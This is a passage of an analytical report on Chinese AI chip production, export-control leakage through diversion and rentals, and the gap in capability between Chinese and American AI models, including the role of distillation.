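- in 2026, 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200;
- in 2028, 11 × 9 ≈ 100.

Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would double relative to Nvidia's in two years, but almost all of the improvement in memory supply beyond that would only offset the growing gap between the two companies' chips. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, which often matters more for inference. By that measure, its output from Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

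### Foreign machines, parts and servicing

A 950DT with SMIC's logic and CXMT's memory would be designed and made by Chinese companies, but the factories that make it would still depend on foreign suppliers. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT buys advanced equipment from Japan to make the vertical connections in HBM, and that foreign companies supply important components to Chinese toolmakers. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, partly to equip its own factories and partly to copy the machines.

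The stacking plan makes China depend on another foreign supplier. Besi, a Dutch company, leads the market for machines that bond individual dies to wafers. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first six months of that year. The Chinese toolmaker Naura showed a rival machine in March 2026.

Stockpiles protect a factory against a ban on new machines, but much less against a ban on servicing, which Anthropic wants policymakers to restrict. The output estimates above do not account for such a ban. If, for illustration, a factory without foreign servicing lost 10% of its remaining capacity each year, it would have 59% left after five years. SMIC could probably keep up its AI chip production despite that loss by making fewer phone chips, since AI chips need only a small part of its advanced capacity. CXMT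 would find the loss harder to absorb because it is already short of HBM.

This is the least documented bottleneck. The true rate of decline could be much higher or lower than 10%, depending on how much Chinese engineers have learned to repair by themselves and how many spare parts they have.

### What cheap electricity can and cannot do

McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in every main input to AI, including electricity, except computing power. Plentiful, cheap electricity lets China accept the higher power consumption of its AI systems. According to 3DTested, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its 910C chips, can outperform Nvidia's 72-chip racks in a type of arithmetic common in training but uses four times as much power.

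However, electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Huawei's entire 2026 output of 1.5 million chips would need only three gigawatts, even if each chip drew two kilowatts including cooling and networking. China's grid could supply many times more. Individual sites have tighter limits. Liao described about 200,000 cards as a relatively conservative size for one campus, given how China delivers power to data centres.

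The advantage would matter more if the United States ran short of power. If Huawei made 2% as much computing power as Nvidia, but a quarter of Nvidia's chips sat idle for lack of electricity, Huawei would have 2.7% as much computing power in use as Nvidia. That gain would be useful, but far smaller than the gain from doubling the supply of memory. Nvidia's customers could also install the idle chips in countries with spare power.

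### A projection to 2035

Suppose Huawei makes 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. To reach half of Nvidia's output, that ratio must grow 25-fold. Getting there by 2035 means multiplying the ratio by about 1.5 every year (25^(1/8)), and getting there by 2032 means multiplying it by about 1.9 every year (25^(1/5)).

These rates are relative to Nvidia, which is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output roughly doubles each year between 2026 and 2028. If that continued, Huawei would have to triple its own output every year to reach half of Nvidia's by 2035. If Nvidia's growth slowed to 20% a year, Huawei's output would have to grow by a factor of 1.8 each year. Huawei's shipments grew by a factor of about 1.6 in 2025 and may grow by a factor of 1.9 in 2026, with the help of foreign memory.

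Changing the starting point has a surprisingly small effect on the growth that China needs.

| Assumption | Share in 2027 | Yearly growth in share to reach half by 2032 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei against Nvidia, McGuire's high case | 2% | 1.90 times | 1.50 times |
| Huawei against Nvidia, McGuire's median case | 1% | 2.19 times | 1.63 times |
| All Chinese makers against Nvidia | 2.5% | 1.82 times | 1.45 times |
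| All Chinese makers against all American designers | 1.1% | 2.15 times | 1.61 times |
| Huawei against Nvidia, with EUV doubling its chips' speed | 2% | Too early for EUV to help much | 1.37 times from everything else |

The third row is based on Huawei keeping about 80% of Chinese output, but its share may be lower. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips this year, and Huawei's $12 billion would be 57% of that. If Huawei's share is 57%, all Chinese makers together would start at 3.5% of Nvidia's output, and that percentage would have to grow 1.39-fold each year to reach 50% by 2035.

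The fourth row adds the chips that Google, Amazon and other American companies design for themselves. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia gets 44% of the world's HBM in 2027. If its American rivals used the rest equally well, total American output would be about 2.3 times Nvidia's. This somewhat overstates the American total, because a little of the HBM goes elsewhere and other chips may deliver less computing power per unit of HBM. Still, leaving out Google and Amazon raises the estimate of China's output relative to America's by more than leaving out Cambricon and Alibaba lowers it.

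In the last row, EUV lets SMIC catch up with TSMC's density, which doubles the speed of Huawei's chips by 2035. To reach half of Nvidia's output, China would still need a 12.5-fold improvement from more memory, more chips and better packaging. If Huawei's share stayed at 2% until EUV arrived in 2030, it would then have to grow 1.9-fold each year to reach half by 2035.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China starts two million memory wafers a month and devotes 30% of them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei then makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 100 million from Nvidia in 2028. If Nvidia grew by 50% a year after 2028, the middle of Huawei's range would be 6.7% of Nvidia's output in 2030. Huawei would then be on track to reach half of Nvidia's output by 2035, provided it kept up the same relative growth for five more years. Another estimate puts China's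 memory capacity in 2030 at 1.4 million wafers a month, which would reduce Huawei's output by about a third.

A less demanding projection extends Epoch AI's figures for chips with Chinese HBM. These chips' computing power rises from 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1% in 2028, so that percentage grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, Huawei would reach 11% in 2035. The same method puts the memory bandwidth of Huawei's output at more than half of Nvidia's. Two years of estimates are weak evidence for either projection, especially since CXMT can raise a poor yield to a good one only once.

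China therefore looks very unlikely to produce half as much computing power as Nvidia by 2032, and doing so by 2035 would require nearly everything to go well. About a tenth by 2035 is easier to defend. If Nvidia's output grew by only 20% a year after 2028, a tenth of it in 2035 would be about 36 million H100-equivalents, more than Nvidia is making for the whole world in 2026. With that much computing power, China could run a very large AI industry on its own chips while remaining far behind the United States in total.

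## How much foreign computing power still reaches China

Chinese companies use more computing power than Chinese-made chips provide. They buy some American chips lawfully and rent others in data centres abroad. They also obtain chips through diversion, the movement of controlled chips from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one. Nvidia reports its lawful sales, but analysts have to infer diversion from customs records, court cases and market prices. Rented chips don't appear in Chinese customs records because they never enter the country.

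### Lawful sales

Most of Nvidia's lawful AI chip sales to China in 2024 and early 2025 were of the H20, a weakened chip. SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s in 2024, worth about $12 billion. Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion of them in the quarter to April 2025, or about 380,000 at the same price per chip, before the US began to require a licence. The US allowed sales again that summer, but the Chinese government discouraged purchases and sales stayed close to zero. If the forecast was right, China has about 1.4 million H20s. Each has 15% of an H100's peak speed, so together they match the peak speed of about 210,000 H100s, though their fast memory makes them more useful for inference than that figure suggests.

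The H200 is as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so it is much better than the H20 for training. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each can buy up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), so the ten could buy at most a million. China may approve fewer than 200,000 in total, according to a report by The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

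Deliveries have been smaller still. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200 (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, which is consistent with reports that several large internet companies received about 10,000 each. These sales were about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in worldwide data-centre revenue that quarter. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments without explaining why.

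Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each. Either the stockpile is smaller than reported or Nvidia had not counted most of it as sales to China. If the count is right, the stockpile has about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Most licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

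ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. If each card had a TPP just under the 4,800 limit, the order would match about 900,000 H100s in peak speed. Graphics cards have slower memory than AI chips and are harder to link together, so the order would add much less to China's capacity for training large models than that many H100s would.

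### What customs records show about diversion

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 2026) compares customs records and finds that China reports 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. The figures differ because Taiwan lists the country it ships a server to, while China lists the country that made it. Suppose Taiwan ships one server directly to China and 74 to Malaysia, and traders there send all 74 on to China. Taiwan will correctly record one server sent to China, and China will correctly record 75 from Taiwan.

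The gap therefore shows that most of these servers reached China through other countries. They may not have contained restricted chips, because ordinary servers fall in the same customs category and need no licence.

Prices help to distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues calculate that the servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. If an ordinary server costs $10,000 and an AI server with eight chips costs $450,000, an average of $400,000 would mean that 89% of the servers were AI servers. The average also jumped in 2026 and is higher than the average for servers sent to the United States.

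Some innocent explanations remain. Customs officers might count a full rack as one unit, so 40 ordinary servers at $10,000 each could appear as one $400,000 machine. That would not explain the jump in 2026 unless traders changed how they pack or declare their goods. Some of the expensive servers might also contain chips that China may lawfully buy. Licensed H200s are unlikely to explain many of these servers, because the easier licensing policy covers only direct exports from the United States.

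Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips. The estimate excludes chips that smugglers hide from Chinese customs and chips that travel by other routes. The SemiAnalysis researchers believe re-exports from the United States are an even larger source than Southeast Asia.

### The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts

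SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If they were all H100s, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts with cooling and networking, there would be about 1.1 million. If they were all from the next generation, Blackwell, and drew two kilowatts each, there would be 750,000. At 2.5 H100s per Blackwell chip, their peak speed would equal that of about 1.9 million H100s. Either total in H100s exceeds Huawei's entire output for 2026.

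The public trade data support only part of this estimate. If the 220,000 chips from 2026 were Blackwells, they would draw about 0.44 gigawatts. The rest must have arrived in earlier years or by routes the data miss, and for those SemiAnalysis relies partly on private sources that outsiders cannot check.

An independent estimate is lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. That many H100s would draw about 0.2 gigawatts, so three years of smuggling at that rate would add up to 0.6 gigawatts. Both estimates could be right if diversion has grown quickly since 2024, as the jump in server prices suggests.

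Court cases involve much smaller amounts. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case over at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. An indictment in New York in March 2026 alleged that a Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers for customers in China, and that at least $510 million of them went there within a few weeks. Prosecutors can charge only what they find and can prove, so these cases give only a minimum for the total diverted. They also confirm that a single buyer can divert chips on a large scale.

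Even if diversion is as large as SemiAnalysis thinks, it falls well short of Chinese demand. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. This supports the weaker version of the denial argument, that leaky controls still raise China's costs.

Nvidia no longer disputes that diversion happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), does not estimate how much is smuggled. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could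 stop smuggling alone.

People still disagree about whether Nvidia should have known more. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what the government told the company. If officials gave Nvidia specific warnings, better compliance by the company might have stopped some of the flow; otherwise, the weakness was in the government's own enforcement.

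### Rented chips and Megaspeed

Singapore-based Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Some Chinese companies used rented chips both to train and to run models, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, Associated Press, 2026).

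Nvidia's reported deals with one rental company, Megaspeed, total $12 billion. At $40,000 a chip, that would buy about 300,000 chips. If they were all Blackwells, their combined peak speed would equal that of about 750,000 H100s, which is close to a year of Huawei's output. However, Megaspeed may not have received all of the chips or rented all of them to Chinese customers.

Any Megaspeed chips that traders moved to China would count as diverted, not rented. Huang told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that recent press reports had raised more questions and Nvidia was still investigating. Adding Megaspeed's purchases to SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts could count some chips twice.

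The government was also slow to act on Megaspeed. According to TechSpot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had pressed for action for months while the Commerce Department stood in the way.

Chinese companies can also use computing power outside Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues point out that they may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The November rule works through licences to export chips, so it does not obviously cover chips that stay in the United States.

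### First effects of the November 2026 rule

The rule interrupted the supply of chips to Southeast Asia within days. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro then told customers in those countries that they could not ship servers already on order. The halt may last only until the companies work out how to comply.

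Some Nvidia sellers now refuse to supply companies that rent *any* capacity to Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). This is stricter than the rule, which still allows rentals below its 12 million TPP threshold. Earlier, Nvidia refused supply only to customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese firms. A seller with plenty of other buyers loses less by turning away a Chinese-linked customer than by risking a violation.

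Thousands of B300s, a type of Blackwell chip, have come up for resale since the rule took effect. Many were meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Stan also reports that B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month. The small fall suggests that other customers are taking up much of the capacity, but one month of prices is weak evidence.

Banks have become more cautious too. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that four loans worth $7.8 billion for data centres that serve Chinese companies face delays or extra reviews. No deal had been reported cancelled by late November. If cloud contracts are cancelled, most cancellations will probably come around the licensing deadline in February 2027. Some operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their chips, which suggests they do not expect to get a licence.

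Chinese companies are preparing to do more of their computing at home. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Faisal's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Shift 2027 Nvidia Budgets to Homegrown Chips* (2026) reports that Tencent may move up to half of its budget, but that all three are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before settling on an amount. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so some of this money may only raise prices in 2027.

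### What strict enforcement would remove

The table gives low and high estimates of the computing power Chinese companies have gained since the start of 2024, in millions of H100-equivalents. The figures for diverted and rented chips are rough.

| Source | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips, 2025 and 2026 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Lawful H20s and H200s | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Diverted chips | 0.6 | 1.9 |
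| Chips rented abroad | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **3.2** | **5.6** |
| **Foreign share** | **41%** | **66%** |

The first row is Huawei's output plus a quarter for other Chinese makers. For diverted chips, the low case assumes that 140,000 H100s a year were diverted in 2024 and 2025, and that half of the suspicious trade in 2026 was in AI servers. The high case uses SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts and assumes all the chips were Blackwells. For rented chips, the low case assumes Chinese customers use half of what Megaspeed could have bought for $12 billion, and the high case assumes they rent twice that amount from all suppliers together.

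The true foreign share could be higher, because the table leaves out American chips that China bought before 2024 and counts Huawei chips with foreign memory as Chinese. It could be lower than the high case if some Megaspeed chips appear in two rows.

Strict enforcement could end most foreign rentals, which make up about an eighth of the total in the low case and a quarter in the high case. It would also stop new diverted chips from arriving, though it could not recover chips already in China. Diverted chips add about 0.3 million H100-equivalents a year in the low case and 1.1 million in the high case, where as many chips come through the United States as through Southeast Asia. The high figure is about as much as all Chinese chipmakers will produce in 2026. Ending diversion would therefore cut the combined yearly supply of Chinese-made and diverted chips by a fifth to a half.

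Beijing could offset part of this loss by letting in the H200s in Hong Kong, if their licences allow it. The full 600,000 would more than replace the rented chips in the low case and replace 40% of them in the high case.

These totals understate how much losing foreign computing power would hurt training. The Information reported that Chinese officials were willing to allow limited H200 purchases for training but wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference. A company that loses a rented cluster in Malaysia can move its chatbot to Huawei's chips with moderate effort, but it may have to delay or scale back training for its next model.

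## How far apart American and Chinese models are

Chinese labs have much less computing power than American ones, but their best models are less than a year behind. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests, China's best model in July 2026 was about as capable as the best American models of five months earlier. On other tests, the gap ranges from a few weeks to eight months.

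### Turning test scores into months

A capability gap in months is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Calculating it requires scoring old and new models on the same scale. A single test rarely provides such a scale, because newer models soon get nearly everything right.

Epoch AI builds its index from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method. It estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark, to fit this curve as closely as possible to the observed scores:

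score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.

Since September 2024, the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, and an American model has always held it. At that rate, a seven-point gain takes about six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 156.2, on 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 158.6, on 5 March. There are three reasonable ways to date the gap:

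- counting from GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to beat K3, gives 4.4 months;
- counting from GPT-5.3 Codex, the last American leader that K3 beats, gives 5.3 months;
- the American trend line was 6.1 points above K3 on its release day, and 6.1 ÷ 14 × 12 gives 5.2 months.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which means a gap of three to seven months by the trend-line method.

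These methods all measure how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. Chinese labs could need longer than five months to reach today's American level if they improve more slowly than American labs did.

### What governments and independent testers found

The US government tests Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI (2026) later judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

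The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, but Epoch AI's data support CAISI's result for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 149.2 on Epoch's index, a score an American model first passed 8.5 months earlier. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

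CAISI's figure is still a poor measure of the national gap because V4 Pro was not China's best model. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and it was only five months behind on Epoch AI's index.

In 70 tests of narrow hacking skills by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the institute puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat wider on long attacks. UK AISI did not tune its setup for open models, so its results may slightly understate their abilities.

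The UK and US governments tested Kimi K3 together. One test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) asked models to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Another asked them to break into a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The table adds two civilian tests from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

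| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, rated by people (Code Arena: Frontend) | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| Expert-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | About 39% | Close to 90% for some |
| Chrome flaws that the model used to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |

K3 was the first Chinese model to lead the web-page ranking. On the usual rating scale, its 48-point lead means that people would prefer its page to the runner-up's about 57% of the time. American models lead in mathematics and hacking by much wider margins.

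Alibaba has since released Qwen4-Max, which outperformed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the same month.

The independent benchmark GDPx gives a broader comparison of the autumn models, with 206 difficult tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. American models took the first six places, and the sixth scored 10.1%, so the best American score was at least 1.9 times the best Chinese one. Safety filters blocked the top American models from some tasks, so the difference in ability may be larger.

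### Whether the gap is widening

The table applies the same calculation to earlier Chinese models, using Epoch AI's scores. Each lag is the time between the release of the first American model with at least the same score and the release of the Chinese model.

| Best Chinese model | Released | First American model to match it | Lag in months | Points behind the American leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
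| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | GPT-4 | 13.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | o3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | o3 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | 5.2 |

DeepSeek-R1's lag depends heavily on which American model it is measured from. OpenAI's o1 had passed R1's score only five weeks before R1 came out, but R1 came out more than four months after o1-mini, the most recent leading American model it outscored. Epoch AI's own calculation, with data to December 2025, gives an average gap between American and Chinese models of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

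The lag narrowed sharply in 2024, widened during 2025 and narrowed again in the first half of 2026, with no clear long-term trend. It grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model appears, so it is shortest on the day such a model is released. By mid-August, K3 was still the best Chinese model on the index, and its lag had grown to 5.3 months.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the gap grew in points even though it shrank in months. The best American models were improving unusually fast, by about 17 points a year, so each month of delay meant a larger gap in points. This helps explain why analysts disagreed that spring about whether the gap was widening. CAISI's report showed it widening, while the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a private ranking, showed it holding steady.

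Some sources give the gap as a percentage of test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. These percentages depend on how hard the tests are.

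Suppose two models are six index points apart and take two benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1. On the easy one, whose difficulty is 30 points below the weaker model's capability, they score 95% and 97%, so the weaker model is about 2% behind. On the hard one, whose difficulty is 10 points above the stronger model's capability, they score 17% and 27%, so the weaker model is 38% behind. A model can therefore be 3% behind the leader on familiar tests and score only half as much on GDPx.

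The choice of test also explains the claim that China has already caught up, which Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute made after K3's release, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 trailed only two American models, both less than six weeks old. scaling01 calculates a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on that index, but notes that 58% of its weight comes from agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models do best.

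Last summer, the American lead came mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, the only companies clearly ahead of K3 on Epoch AI's index in mid-August. K3 scored slightly above the best models from Google, xAI and Meta, though the differences were within the margin of error. Google has since recovered, and its models rank fifth and sixth on GDPx. The national gap could therefore change quickly if one or two companies slowed down or withheld their best models.

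### What the tests miss

Public tests leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, or an early version of it, from 24 February 2026. scaling01 estimates it would score 161 on Epoch AI's index, a level no public model reached until 23 April. Between those dates, public scores understated the American lead by at least 2.4 points, or about two months. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American labs spend longer on safety testing, which would delay their releases more.

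Labs can also train for the tests. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or the use of very long documents. Some critics accused Moonshot of "benchmaxxing", or training a model to do well on standard tests at the expense of general use. Moonshot acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best American models, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. American labs have the same incentive to train for tests, so the most useful tests have tasks that developers have not seen.

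Average scores can hide differences in reliability. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six or seven. If those rates held, K3 would need seven attempts for a better-than-even chance of success, while the best American models would need one. The relative difference grows when work has several such stages. A model that succeeds 65% of the time at each stage would complete two stages 42% of the time, compared with 1% for a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but the difference is large enough to matter to a business that wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

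None of these tests measures how many copies of a model a country can run. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). If each weight takes up one byte, just loading the model requires 2.8 terabytes of memory, or twenty of Huawei's 950DT chips. scaling01 also judges that K3 reasons less efficiently than American models. A model that writes twice as much intermediate reasoning to reach the same answer can serve about half as many users on the same chips. American companies could therefore run far more AI even if the capability gap closed.

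### Distillation

American labs say that part of China's progress comes from copying. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses, details of the requests and shared infrastructure. That month, OpenAI made a similar accusation to Congress about DeepSeek. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House accused the company of theft and Anthropic backed the accusation, according to a headline listed in NewsNow's *Kimi K3 News*.

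The accounts are good evidence that Chinese labs tried to distil Claude, although outsiders can't check Anthropic's tracing. They are much weaker evidence of how much distillation helped, because the number of copied answers doesn't determine a model's quality. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax made more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000. Yet MiniMax's best model scored 147.8 on Epoch AI's index in June, well below the best models from Moonshot and DeepSeek.

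DeepSeek has denied deliberate copying. When it published its R1 research in *Nature* in 2025, it said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but accepted that web pages in its training data contained some text from them. That is plausible, since AI-written text is now common online, but DeepSeek has not released the training data needed to check its account. Moonshot has published K3's weights and a technical report, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes. Outsiders can use these to study K3's design, but they can't tell from the weights where each training example came from.

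#### How much a lab can copy

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the probability that the teacher model gives to every possible next word. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the model's output text, and often only a summary of its reasoning. The customer can still train a student on those answers, or use the closed model to grade the student's work.

DeepSeek showed how well copying a stronger model can work when it trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same starting model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. Copying therefore gave the smaller model most of R1's skill at this task, with much less work. A model with only 1.5 billion weights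 solved 28.9% after training on R1's examples, so the smaller model's capacity also matters.

Distillation does much less to replace pre-training. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. A lab still has to build a strong base model with its own chips before it can make good use of the copied answers.

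Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, thinks that Moonshot distilled Claude, probably mostly Fable 5, but that this accounts for only part of K3's ability. The timing supports the latter point, since Anthropic released Fable 5 just 37 days before K3 came out. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in post-training, but could hardly have used them to pre-train a model of that size.

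The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could also help explain K3's weakness at hacking. Public versions of American models refuse many requests to build attacks, so a lab that copies these models gets few examples of attacks. But K3 is also weak at the hardest mathematics, which American models do not refuse to do. Moonshot may simply have had less computing power for training on difficult problems.

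#### If distillation stopped

The effect of stopping distillation completely depends on whether it gives Chinese labs a single boost or helps them with every new generation. If it adds two points to a Chinese model's score just once, losing it would widen the gap once, by about 1.7 months. If it instead provides two of the 14 points by which Chinese models improve each year, the gap would grow by about 1.7 months every year, from five months to nearly 14 after five years.

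A small or moderate effect looks more likely than a collapse. Chinese labs would keep the models they have already trained, and they could use their own larger models as teachers. K3's preliminary index score was exactly on the Chinese trend line, according to Mowshowitz, so it gives no sign of a sudden boost from Fable 5. But Chinese labs may have been distilling throughout the period that produced the trend, in which case it already includes the benefit.

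scaling01 notes that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, and considers distillation one possible cause. Another is that followers can see which methods and products worked for the leader. A better test would be to block Chinese access effectively and watch the next two or three generations of models. If they stayed on trend, distillation was not doing much. American labs would find such a block hard to enforce, because resellers can hide who is using an account.

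### Whether the models are becoming different in kind

Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts American labs, which use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, with Chinese labs, which accept somewhat lower performance to save computing power. That contrast fits Epoch AI's estimate that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about one-sixteenth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5 and scored 3.9 points lower. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

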